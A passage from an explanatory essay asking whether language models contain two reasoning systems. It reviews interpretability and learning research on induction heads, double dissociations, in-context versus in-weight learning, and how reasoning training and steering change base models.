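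The heads therefore seem to suppress copying in general, even when the copied answer is true. A corrective system would have to respond to some sign that an answer is wrong, and these heads apparently don't. Some heads also behave differently depending on the subject matter. One head in layer 24 of Pythia-6.9B favours copying when the answer is a place, but the fact when the answer is a language.

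### Two ways to copy

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes a clearer case of two mechanisms, using an idea from research on reading. Psychologists distinguish a route that converts letters into sounds from a route that goes directly from a written word to its meaning. People with damage to the first route can have deep dyslexia, in which they understand words without access to their sound or spelling. One patient, described in 1966, read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school".

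Copying can also work in two ways. A person can copy a string of nonsense only character by character, but can copy a meaningful phrase in larger pieces. An ordinary induction head copies one token at a time, which is enough for nonsense. It seems less suited to translation, because a word and its translation often have different numbers of tokens. Feucht and colleagues proposed that models also have *concept induction heads*, which copy the meaning of a whole word.

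They found these heads by looking for ones that help the model predict more than the next token. Suppose the model splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". The test has three steps.

1. One prompt contains a string of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same string again followed by "w". The model can continue with "ax" by copying.
2. A second prompt has different tokens in its first half, so it contains no "waxwing" to copy.
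3. The researchers copy one head's activity from the first prompt into the second, at the token just before the final "w". They then measure how much the probability of "ax" rises.

At that position the model is still predicting "w", so a head that makes "ax" more likely one step later is probably carrying information about the whole word. To find token heads, the researchers used random tokens instead of words and measured the effect on the very next token. To check whether concept heads just carry lists of tokens, they also measured effects on the second of two random tokens. The largest of these effects were at most a third as large as those for real names and terms.

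In all four models tested, few heads scored highly on both measures. When a model was about to copy a word, its token heads attended to the word's first token, while its concept heads attended to the last, where models tend to store the meaning of the whole word.

Feucht and colleagues then disabled the highest-scoring heads of each kind. They gave the models a list of ten words and the first nine entries of a second list, which repeated the words, translated them, or gave their synonyms or antonyms. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7b.

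| Task | Token heads disabled | Concept heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense | Fails | Largely unaffected |
| Copying English words | Largely unaffected | Largely unaffected |
| Translations, synonyms and antonyms | Largely unaffected | Much worse |

English words survived both kinds of damage because a model can copy them by either route.

The effect on whole sentences was more striking. With 32 token heads disabled, the models kept much of the meaning but lost the exact form, as the patient with deep dyslexia did. Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it should have repeated exactly, leaving out a phrase and changing "in many cases have caught myself" to "I have caught myself many times", for example. Llama-3-8b rewrote a four-line Python loop as a single line that did the same thing.

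In another experiment, concept heads supplied the meaning of a translated word, while something else determined its language. The researchers recorded these heads' activity while Llama-2-7b was translating the word for "child" from Spanish into Italian, then inserted it while the model was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child".

A third group, called function vector heads, carries information about the task. Copying their activity from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one made the model translate the German word into English. Disabling either these heads or the concept induction heads damages translation, so the model needs both. Feucht and colleagues say function vector heads are the same as the symbolic induction heads that Yang and colleagues found in work on abstract patterns. Translating a word therefore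 takes more than the two routes in the paper's title.

The separation was also weaker in some models. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling token heads impaired translation, synonyms and antonyms as well as the copying of nonsense. The researchers had no good explanation, but noted that Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others, so its two routes might still be partly fused. In OLMo-2-7b, disabling concept heads also impaired the copying of nonsense. Some of that model's concept heads had behaved like token heads earlier in training, which suggests that concept heads can develop from token heads.

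The evidence supports two mechanisms for copying, but neither corresponds well to Type 1 or Type 2 processing. Both operate within a single forward pass. The token route is more rule-based, but also more mechanical. The concept route depends on meaning, yet it carries a word's meaning precisely enough for the model to translate the word.

### What a double dissociation can show

The pattern in Llama-2-7b is a double dissociation, which neuropsychologists have long used to argue that the mind has separate parts. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) explains the reasoning with a damaged knee. Someone with a bad knee may be unable to run but still walk normally. Walking may still use the knee but put less strain on it than running does. If another injury stopped someone walking but not running, the difference in strain could no longer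 explain both cases.

Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, discusses two patients who show such a pattern in reading. One read 55 percent of abstract words and 36 percent of concrete ones, while the other read 13 percent of abstract words and 67 percent of concrete ones. Each patient did better than the other on one kind of word. If one had done better on both, the two might simply have had different amounts of damage to a single resource that the tasks use in different ways. The traditional conclusion from their actual scores would be that people have separate modules for abstract and concrete words.

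In *Double dissociation without modularity*, Plaut (1995) showed that this conclusion doesn't follow. He used a network from *Deep dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) that had learned to pronounce 40 written words by way of their meanings. Each meaning was a pattern of features, and concrete words had more features than abstract ones. One set of connections carried information from the letters towards the meaning. Another formed a "clean-up" loop that moved a rough pattern of features towards the nearest meaning the network had learned.

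The network used both sets of connections for both kinds of word, but to different degrees. Concrete words had more features for the clean-up loop to use, so they depended more on the loop, while abstract words depended more on the direct connections from the letters. The network mainly lost abstract words when Plaut removed some of those direct connections, and mainly lost concrete words when he damaged the loop. This is a double dissociation, although no part of the network was reserved for either kind of word.

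Bullinaria accepts the result but thinks the disagreement is mostly about terminology. The two places Plaut damaged do different jobs, so someone could call them modules, though not modules for abstract and concrete words. He suggests that researchers avoid the word "module" and describe what each part of a network does.

Malharin and colleagues made 100 damaged copies of a simpler network, which had only two sets of connections, and treated each copy as a patient. Removing random connections between letters and meanings usually harmed abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies lost more of their concrete words. Two patients could therefore show opposite problems after damage to the same place. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, which also describes a network with a single mechanism, attributes such cases to the two ends of a bell curve. In Bullinaria's simulations,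 however, such accidental double dissociations disappeared as networks grew larger and each connection mattered less.

People may still have a separate system for abstract words. *Is there a semantic system for abstract words?* argues from patients and brain imaging that they have an additional one. Plaut's result shows only that a double dissociation can't establish it. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concludes that researchers have to judge each case together with other evidence.

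Such evidence exists for token and concept heads. The result is unlikely to be due to chance, because Feucht and colleagues chose the heads by their scores before disabling them and tested 1,024 prompts per task. The two groups also attend to different tokens, and the translation experiment shows directly what concept heads carry. This is more than neuropsychologists usually know about a damaged brain. But Plaut's lesson still applies to the tasks. Llama-2-7b has no separate module for translation or for copying nonsense, because translation also needs function vector heads, and token heads also help to copy ordinary English.

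### A default of not answering

Circuits can compete over whether a model answers at all, not only over which answer it gives. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no record of such a sports figure. In the attribution graph, one path through features related to sport promoted naming a sport, but a stronger path through "can't answer" features promoted the apology.

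The "can't answer" features seem to be active by default when a user asks Haiku a question, and unfamiliar names activate them further. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answered "Basketball".

Interventions supported most of this account. When the researchers activated the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, Haiku named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave uncertain replies such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Haiku decline to answer about Jordan. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

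The same circuit can help explain why a model makes things up. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the familiar-name and known-answer features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. Haiku had apparently treated a familiar name as a sign that it had the answer, which resembles people's use of the recognition heuristic.

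The circuit has a default and an intervention, but it nearly reverses the default-interventionist account. By default, Haiku declines to answer, and quick recognition of a name removes that restraint. Both the default and the recognition occur within a forward pass. When the researchers gave Haiku the start of a sentence about Batkin's sport without the usual chat format, it guessed pickleball, so the restraint is tied to its role as an assistant.

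### What would make them two systems?

Competing circuits would support the dual-systems thesis if they met three criteria:

- **Stability:** the same components keep the same roles across different tasks.
- **Shared properties:** the components in each group have more in common than the effect by which researchers picked them out.
- **A general division of labour:** the two groups account for much of what the model does, beyond a single kind of question.

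The heads that determine whether the model answers "Apple" or "Google" are not very stable, since their effects vary with the topic and some even reverse. Token and concept heads are more stable. In at least some models, disabling token heads had similar effects on word lists, sentences and computer code.

Work on simulated language disorders gives another reason for caution. In people, damage to Broca's area mainly impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area mainly impairs comprehension, a textbook double dissociation. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for sets of attention heads whose removal makes a model answer like people with one disorder or the other. Even without the heads that tied in both rankings, the two sets shared 383 heads, far more than the 156 expected by chance. A set that produced one disorder on one task rarely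 produced the same disorder on another.

Concept heads meet the second criterion to some extent. Feucht and colleagues selected them for their effect on later tokens, then found that they also attend to the ends of words, lie mostly in the early and middle layers, and carry meaning across languages. But to have the defining properties of Type 1 and Type 2 processing, one group of heads would have to run on every input with little demand on anything like working memory, and the other would have to become necessary when a task required the model to reason from a supposition.

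The broadest division of labour in a transformer is between attention and MLPs. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), damage to MLPs tended to produce vague or formulaic text that drifted from the prompt, while damage to attention produced different symptoms. But the two parts alternate in every layer and both contribute to every token, so they are more like stages in one process than two systems that could each produce an answer.

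There is also no reason to expect exactly two groups. Translation involves at least concept heads and function vector heads, and token heads are available for exact copying. Llama 3.1 8B uses six groups of neurons to add numbers. On medical questions, Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku seemed to use many heuristics in parallel, some more clinically sound than others.

Studies of competing circuits can make a division into two systems look more natural than it is. If a prompt has two possible answers, such as "Google" and "Apple", each component either raises one relative to the other or makes no difference. Subtracting the score for "Apple" from the score for "Google" therefore sorts the components that affect the result into two groups, however many mechanisms they belong to.

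For a fairer test that doesn't start with two competing answers, researchers could disable many small groups of components, one at a time, and measure how each change affects a wide range of tasks. If the model had two systems, the tasks should fall into two families, each impaired by disabling a different set of components. Researchers should then be able to use the same two sets to predict which new tasks would suffer.

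## Can one network contain two ways of learning?

A single network can learn in two ways. It can pick up a pattern from examples in its input, which is fast but has little lasting effect, or it can learn through changes to its weights, which is slower but lasts. Psychologists have explained a similar contrast in people by assuming two learning systems. Experiments on small networks show that one set of components can produce much of this contrast, although the researchers built part of it in through their choice of training data.

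### Fast rules and slow habits

A beginner at chess can work out how the knight moves from a few examples, but needs years to develop a feel for complicated positions. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, use this contrast to introduce two kinds of human learning, which respond differently to the order of examples. When people learn to sort lines into two categories and length alone decides the category, they learn better if the examples are blocked, with all of one category before the other. If the category depends on length and angle together, in a way that is hard to put into words, they learn better if the examples are interleaved (randomly mixed). In the experiment that Russin and colleagues set out to model, both advantages were modest, at 0.47 standard deviations for blocking and 0.33 for interleaving.

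One common explanation is that people have an explicit system, which tests possible rules in working memory, and a procedural system, which gradually builds associations. Blocking helps the explicit system because it makes the shared feature easier to notice.

The theory of complementary learning systems divides learning differently. James McClelland, who built the past-tense network with Rumelhart, proposed it with colleagues in 1995. In this theory, the hippocampus quickly stores individual experiences, while the neocortex slowly extracts general knowledge from many of them. A network that changes its weights quickly to store something new tends to overwrite what it already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The hippocampus avoids this by storing the new experience separately and replaying it to the cortex over time. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025),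 which McClelland co-wrote, describes the theory and applies it to language models. Fast learning in this sense doesn't require inferring a rule, as when people remember where they parked this morning.

### Sorting with and without a rule

Russin and colleagues adapted the line-sorting experiment for small transformers. Each of the 64 items combined two features, each with eight possible values. In the rule-like version, one feature determined the category. In the rotated version, the boundary between the categories was turned by 45 degrees, so both features mattered. The researchers gave the networks 32 items to learn from, either blocked or interleaved, and tested them on the other 32.

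Some networks started from random weights and could learn only by changing them. Others first went through metalearning, which meant practising on 12,000 similar tasks with the examples in the input until they could learn a new task from its examples alone. The researchers then froze these networks' weights to test in-context learning by itself. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024) give the accuracies in an earlier version of the study, *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks*.

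| Task | Order | In-weight learning only (studied items) | In-context learning only (new items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-like | Blocked | 50.0% | 99.1% |
| Rule-like | Interleaved | 100.0% | 88.9% |
| Rotated | Blocked | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| Rotated | Interleaved | 97.9% | 62.8% |

The networks in the first column of results scored 50 percent on blocked examples because training on the second category erased what they had learned about the first. When the examples were interleaved, these networks learned the categories with or without a simple rule. In-context learning worked better with a rule, and better still when the examples were blocked.

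Russin and colleagues then let the metalearning networks change their weights as well. On the rotated task, these networks got 100 percent of the studied items right after interleaved training but only 61.8 percent after blocked training. The same networks thus had a blocking advantage on the rule-like task and an interleaving advantage on the rotated one, as people do. But the blocking advantage was for new items before the weights changed, while the interleaving advantage was for studied items afterwards. Further training on the rule-like task soon made up for the disadvantage of interleaved examples.

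### Where does the blue alligator go?

A second task tested whether the networks could combine what they had learned. In the human version, people learned where coloured animals belong on a five-by-five grid. Colour determined the horizontal position and species the vertical one, or the reverse. People saw the nine animals in one full row and one full column, and had to place the other 16. For example, someone who knows that the blue elephant is in column 3 and the red alligator is in row 2 can work out that the blue alligator belongs at (3, 2). After blocked examples, 47 of 58 people generalised in this way, compared with 36 of 60 after interleaved ones.

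Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a network's design could not guarantee this kind of recombination. Networks that learned only by changing their weights mastered the nine studied animals when the examples were interleaved, but failed on the unseen animals whether the examples were interleaved or blocked. After metalearning, networks placed the unseen animals almost perfectly from blocked examples and less accurately from interleaved ones. These networks failed when the researchers rotated the grid so that changing either the colour or the species changed both coordinates.

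Russin and colleagues also gave the nine examples as text to two older language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Both generalised well on the original grid and poorly on the rotated one. Blocked examples helped overall, although the earlier version of the study found no significant advantage for GPT-3.5 alone. Nobody had trained these models on blocked grids. The researchers suggest the models may have acquired the preference from human writing, which tends to keep related examples together. The models could also draw on what they already knew about colours and animals, as people can.

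### Why success leaves little to learn

The two ways of learning interact because errors drive changes to the weights. During training, the interaction works as follows:

1. The network reads the examples and a question, then assigns some probability, p, to the correct answer.
2. The training program calculates the loss, −ln p. This is about 0.01 if p is 0.99, and 0.69 if p is 0.5.
3. The program works backwards from the loss to adjust the weights. The push on the correct answer's logit is proportional to 1 − p, so it is 50 times as strong when p is 0.5 as when it is 0.99.
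4. If the examples in the input were enough to answer the question, the weights therefore change little. If they were not, the weights change more, and blocked training can then cause forgetting.

In most of the experiments, the examples came in the same order in the input as in the weight updates. Russin and colleagues also varied the two orders separately on the rule-like grid. The network generalised well and forgot nothing when examples were blocked in the input and interleaved in the updates. When they were interleaved in the input and blocked in the updates, it generalised poorly and forgot earlier items. These results are stronger evidence that the two effects of order have different causes than the main comparison is.

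The same mechanism produces a trade-off between flexibility and retention. Russin and colleagues randomly hid examples from the network's attention, as a stand-in for a heavier load on working memory. Hiding more examples made the network generalise worse and make more errors during training, but it retained the studied items better when tested without any examples. People who learn under a heavier memory load also learn more slowly and retain more. Michael Frank, a co-author of the study, explains in Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning* (2025) that errors prompt the brain to update long-term memory.

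### How much did the training data build in?

The small networks showed a blocking advantage because every practice task in their metalearning had blocked examples. When Russin and colleagues interleaved the examples in the practice tasks instead, the networks learned new tasks in context equally well in either order.

The preference for simple rules also depended on practice. Networks that had practised on rotated grids could learn new rotated grids in context but did poorly on the original grids. In-context learning therefore works on the kinds of task that earlier training has prepared the network for, and is not inherently rule-based in the sense of favouring one feature at a time. Catastrophic forgetting, by contrast, appeared without special practice.

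Russin and colleagues conclude that in-context and in-weight learning are not separate systems, although their properties match those of the two systems in theories of category learning. In Samuels's terms, the networks have two clusters of properties without two sets of components. This agrees with Plaut's finding that a double dissociation doesn't require separate modules. Shared components could also explain why brain scans show similar regions active during rule-like and rotated tasks.

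A defender of two systems could still point out that in-context learning happens within a forward pass, while in-weight learning requires the correct answer and a training program that runs outside the network. The experiments are therefore clearer evidence for a single store of weights than for a single learning process. Russin and colleagues also expect some specialisation in people, with abilities like in-context learning partly concentrated in the prefrontal cortex.

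### People and transformers on the same task

*Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* (Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield, 2026) compared the two ways of learning in 530 people and in small transformers. People saw an image surrounded by a ring of seven images and seven digits. The correct digit was always three steps clockwise from the matching image in the ring. Nobody told them this rule, so they could either discover it or memorise a digit for each image. New images tested the rule, and familiar images without a match in the ring tested memory.

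The variety of the training images largely determined what people learned. When every image was new, they scored 86 percent on the rule test and 7 percent on the memory test, where guessing would give 10 percent. When a few images appeared over and over, they scored 17 percent on the rule test and 97 percent on the memory test. The transformers showed almost the same reversal. However, in the most repetitive condition, a single image accounted for 139 of the 150 training trials, so the high memory score mostly reflects one memorised digit.

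When half the training was varied and half was repetitive, 17 of 50 people and 31 of 50 transformers learned both the rule and the individual digits. Here the order mattered only for people. Those who saw the varied images first did better on the rule than those who saw them last, and equally well on memory. The transformers forgot whichever strategy they had learned first. This would fit the idea that people have some protection against overwriting, such as a separate fast store, that these transformers lack.

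The researchers also tracked where people looked by blurring the display except for a small area that followed the mouse. People who had learned the rule found the matching image and then moved to its digit. The transformer did something similar with an induction head. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield warn that such similarities don't show that people and transformers use the same algorithm.

### Knowing a fact in context and in the weights

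Large language models also use information differently depending on how they learned it. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either in its input or through fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). In one test, the model was given sentences that named an invented celebrity and then described them, such as one identifying Daphne Barrington as the director of a film. It then had to choose the right name for a description. The model was almost perfect when the sentences were in its input, but its accuracy was near zero after fine-tuning because it chose other names that had come at the end of training sentences.

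Context doesn't always have such a large advantage. When the facts belonged to a rich body of related knowledge, fine-tuned models could sometimes reverse them, perhaps through associations with other facts. Context also helped little when the model had learned only one fact about a category. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested both methods on artificial languages and found that they generalised well only to the language most similar to the one the model had learned.

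A model's weights usually stay fixed once people are using it, so the trade-off that Russin and colleagues describe can operate only during training. They didn't test it in large language models because fine-tuning those is expensive, but Park, Zhang and Tanaka found what looks like the same effect in the Qwen 2.5 models (*New News*, 2025).

Park and colleagues wrote 75 invented news items, including one that defined the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y. A question about this item might ask for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. The larger models could usually answer such questions when the news was in their input, but did poorly after fine-tuning on the news alone. Fine-tuning worked much better when the models first wrote questions and answers about the news and were then trained on them. The researchers call this System-2 fine-tuning, by analogy with deliberate rehearsal,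 though it changes the training data rather than adding a second mechanism to the model.

When Park and colleagues put the news before each question and answer in the training text, the models learned almost nothing they could use later without the news. This is probably because the news already made the answers predictable, leaving little error to change the weights. Textbooks may cause the same problem because they often define a term before using it.

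The gap between what models can do with information in their context and with information in their weights suggests a role for something like the hippocampus. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen and colleagues trained small transformers on facts such as "Plato taught Aristotle" and tested them on the reverse question, who taught Aristotle. They almost always failed when relying on their weights alone, but did very well when the relevant training text was put back into their input. They also needed practice at using such text. When the researchers removed training documents that stated a fact in both directions, accuracy with retrieval was only about 12 percent. The retrieval system was also idealised, because it always supplied a relevant text, which a real memory would have to find.

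## Does training a model to reason give it a second system?

Training a model to reason seems to mostly change when it uses abilities it already has. No study has yet found a second system that the training created. In some models, a few well-chosen words bring out much of the same reasoning without the training. Long training may add some new ability, though, and in at least one model it seems to have given an existing internal signal a new effect. Researchers who report a "System 1" and a "System 2" inside models have usually built the distinction into their choice of examples.

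### How models learn to reason at length

A base model has learned only to predict the next token of existing text. Developers often start turning it into a reasoning model by training it on worked solutions, which teaches it the format of step-by-step reasoning, as *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) describes. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and each success makes similar attempts more likely. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this method became central partly because a program can check the outcome of many reasoning tasks.

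Suppose a model attempts the bat-and-ball problem eight times and correctly answers 5 cents in three of them. Training makes the tokens in those three attempts more likely and the tokens in the other five less likely. If the successful attempts more often include a line checking that the total comes to $1.10, the model will check more often, although nobody taught it to. Another method, distillation, trains a smaller model on text written by a larger reasoning model. Both methods adjust the weights of the existing network without adding new parts.

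*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) compared five distilled reasoning models with five ordinary ones on 100 tasks. The reasoning models wrote an average of 27.6 sentences, compared with 14.4 for the ordinary models. They more often expressed uncertainty, tested an idea on an example, or backtracked, abandoning one approach for another. A larger share of the ordinary models' text added facts.

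These habits explain why many researchers call reasoning models System 2. In *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025) reserve that term for models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. They describe ordinary models such as GPT-4o as fast and intuitive even when they produce a chain of thought. Other researchers treat any chain of thought as System 2, so the same text can be classed as System 1 or System 2 depending on who is describing it.

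### Old skills, new timing?

If training a model to reason only teaches it when to use its skills, a base model should reason well once something else controls when it uses them. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this with a hybrid of a base model and a reasoning model in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*.

1. They sorted sentences from reasoning models' solutions into about 15 groups by their activations. The groups correspond to kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
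2. For each kind of step, they trained a steering vector that made the base model more likely to continue as the reasoning model had.
3. While the base model solved a new problem, the reasoning model processed the same text. Its activations indicated which kind of step should come next, and the program added the matching vector to the base model's activations.

The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. QwQ-32B learned through reinforcement learning, and the other reasoning models through distillation from DeepSeek-R1.

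| Base model | Reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distilled | 66.2 | 68.4 | 78.6 | 17.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 27.8 | 29.6 | 79.8 | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 59.1 | 74.6 | 85.7 | 58.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 59.4 | 74.6 | 86.0 | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4 | 84.4 | 86.4 | 91% |

The best hybrid closed 91 percent of the gap while steering only 12 percent of the tokens. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches models when to use skills they acquired earlier.

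The researchers' controls support a weaker claim about timing. Besides the vectors for particular kinds of step, the hybrid used a general vector trained on random passages of the reasoning model's text. This vector may capture style, such as writing in the first person. With the general vector alone, the best hybrid solved 76.8 percent of the problems. When the researchers kept all the vectors but chose randomly among the kinds of step, it solved 77.8 percent. Correct timing therefore added 6.6 points, a little under a third of the hybrid's total 21-point improvement.

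Besides supplying the timing, the reasoning model helped select the tokens. At each steered position, the program tried several steering strengths and kept the resulting token to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability. Some of the reasoning model's ability could have entered the solution through these choices.

### A signal without a response

Backtracking is perhaps the behavior that looks most like System 2, since a model that writes "10 cents" and then "Wait" seems to be correcting an intuition. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the origin of backtracking in a distilled reasoning model and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B.

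They ran both models on the same solutions, written by the reasoning model. In each model, they averaged the activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before the text backtracked, then subtracted the average over other positions. This gave one steering vector from each model. The two vectors were similar (cosine similarity 0.74).

Adding the base model's vector to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, about as effectively as the reasoning model's own vector. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The logit lens showed that the base model's vector did not directly favour "wait", so the effect wasn't simply a higher score for certain words. The base model therefore seems to represent something that precedes backtracking, but only the reasoning model responds to it by backtracking.

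Both studies found useful parts in base models, but they differ on what training adds. In the hybrid experiment, the base model can already take the right kind of step but lacks the trigger for it, whereas Ward and colleagues found a possible trigger in the base model but not the response to it.

Part of the disagreement may come from differences between the models. Ward and colleagues studied the same Llama-3.1-8B pair for which the hybrid closed only 3.5 percent of the gap on MATH-500, but 56 percent on easier problems. Llama-3.1-8B may lack skills the larger Qwen models have. Distillation may also teach new responses, because the model learns from another model's solutions. Reinforcement learning can only build on solutions the model produces itself.

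The two studies also made their vectors differently. Venhoff and colleagues trained theirs to change the base model's output, while Ward and colleagues averaged activations, which may not produce the vector that works best in the base model. A trained vector might have made Llama-3.1-8B backtrack.

Ward and colleagues' vector is also only part of the mechanism. It was active in much of the text, including places where no backtracking followed, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. Even random noise made the reasoning model write "wait" somewhat more often.

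### How much can one word do?

Later experiments brought out reasoning in base models without steering vectors. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed only the first two tokens of the response from the base model Olmo-3-7B. They set one to a full stop followed by two line breaks and the other to "Okay". This raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 42 to 78 percent, compared with 75 percent for a version trained by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also made the model much more likely to produce this opening unprompted.

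Some other openings roughly doubled the length of responses but lowered accuracy, so length alone doesn't explain why this opening helped. Timing also mattered. Inserting "Okay" at the first or second paragraph raised accuracy from 38 percent to about 70 percent, but inserting it at the third to sixth lowered accuracy to between 23 and 30 percent.

"Okay" got its effect from the training data, where it opened 83 percent of the artificial reasoning examples in a late stage of the base model's training. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and ran a shorter version of the training. When they made the new model start with "Chicken", it solved 37.2 percent of the problems, compared with 2.4 percent for a model trained on the unedited data.

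A base model that can already reason may have been deliberately trained to do so. Olmo-3-7B was trained on many reasoning examples before any reinforcement learning began. Its ability to reason predated the reinforcement learning, but may have come partly from those examples.

On harder problems, the right opening produces only part of the gain from reinforcement learning. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. Making the base model start with "Alright" raised it to 13.2 percent, which is 35 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning.

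The researchers then ran the base model and the trained model side by side. Where the two models disagreed about the most likely next token, the researchers used the trained model's choice, and the base model generated the rest. The trained model supplied only about 4 percent of the tokens, but accuracy rose to 18.4 percent, recovering 90.5 percent of the gain from training. The responses also became nearly twice as long as the base model's own.

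A defender of the two-system view could welcome this result, because in the default-interventionist account Type 2 processing also leaves most intuitive answers alone and steps in occasionally. At those few places, the trained model contributed more than a decision to stop and think. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues used the base model's top choice at such disagreements, after the same opening, accuracy reached only 14.7 percent. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules also failed to reproduce the benefit. The trained model had learned which word to write at which point, and each choice could draw on everything written so far.

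But the same network also produces the rest of the trained model's text, and the experiment does not show that separate components make the important choices. It also can't show whether training enabled the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small model solved after reinforcement learning. Before training, the model failed all 29 when it always chose the most likely token, but when the researchers let it vary its choices, it solved each one at least once in 64 attempts. Luck is an unlikely explanation, since a single attempt succeeded 23.5 percent of the time on average. In these cases, training mostly made the model more reliable. In another experiment, however, 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 percent after progress had seemed to stop.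 The researchers conclude that long training can modestly improve reasoning itself.

### A dial for thinking speed

If fast and slow thinking were separate systems, we might expect a model to switch between them. Lin and colleagues first found something like a switch. The reasoning usually began with "To" or "First" in 100 of the shortest solutions from a distilled model, and with "Okay" or "Alright" in 100 of the longest. Making the model begin with "To" shortened its responses by an average factor of 5.4 across four benchmarks, while it kept about 60 percent of its accuracy.

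To find a direction between the two styles, they then collected short and long correct solutions to the same mathematics problems, kept only the opening steps, and calculated the main direction in which the activations differed. Adding this direction while the model wrote shortened its reasoning, and subtracting it lengthened the reasoning. The table shows how moderate steering affected accuracy and average length on the 2024 AIME problems.

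| Steering | Distilled Qwen-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Towards fast | 60.8%, 8,000 tokens | 76.2%, 12,192 tokens |
| None | 69.2%, 10,680 tokens | 76.7%, 13,627 tokens |
| Towards slow | 73.8%, 14,255 tokens | 78.7%, 15,192 tokens |

The direction came from mathematics but also worked on science and programming questions. Across all models and benchmarks, slower reasoning raised average accuracy by only 0.5 to 1.5 points, depending on the strength of the steering. Steering towards faster reasoning did not always lower accuracy, and on the 2025 AIME problems it raised QwQ-32B's from 65.8 to 67.5 percent.

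Lin and colleagues report a "clear spectrum" of styles as the strength changes, with more checking and backtracking towards the slow end. This looks more like gradual change than a switch between two systems. However, several habits may be changing together. In their earlier study, Venhoff and colleagues found mostly distinct directions for backtracking, expressing uncertainty, testing examples and adding knowledge. If these can vary separately, "slow thinking" is a convenient name for several habits.

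Lin and colleagues also built a program that adjusts the model's speed automatically. It measures how much the predictions of earlier layers differ from the final one and slows the model down when the difference suddenly grows. With the program, average accuracy rose by about 1.3 points and token use fell by 8.6 percent. This resembles De Neys's working model, in which uncertainty starts deliberation. But here the switch is controlled by a program outside the language model, so its success doesn't show that the language model has such a mechanism of its own.

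### Training models towards either style

In *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025) trained models instead of steering them. They prepared 2,000 questions with two answers each, mostly written by GPT-4o. One question is whether a fasting diet is effective. The System 1 answer cites celebrity endorsements, while the System 2 answer considers scientific evidence and individual health. The researchers made the answers similar in length, then trained some copies of two small models to prefer the System 1 answers and others to prefer the System 2 answers.

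The careful style helped with arithmetic. On one set of word problems, a Llama model solved 90.7 percent before this training, 94.4 percent after training towards System 2, and 77.2 percent after training towards System 1. On a set of questions that the researchers classed as common sense, the order was reversed. The original model scored 67.6 percent, the System 2 version 60.9 percent, and the System 1 version 68.2 percent. Most of the gap between the two trained versions arose because System 2 training lowered the score by 6.7 points, while System 1 training raised it by only 0.6.

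Ziabari and colleagues also trained seven models on mixtures of the two styles. Accuracy changed steadily with the proportions, which they take as evidence of a spectrum. But two separate mechanisms could produce the same averages. If a model used one on a quarter of the questions and the other on the rest, its average accuracy would also fall between the extremes. To tell which is happening, researchers would have to check whether individual answers are intermediate or of two distinct kinds.

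Some of the other findings partly reflect the training examples. The System 2 models used more cautious words such as "might", and the System 1 models often committed to an answer sooner, but the researchers had trained them on answers in those styles. This shows that a model can learn either style, not that each style engages a different process.

### Separating knowledge from reasoning

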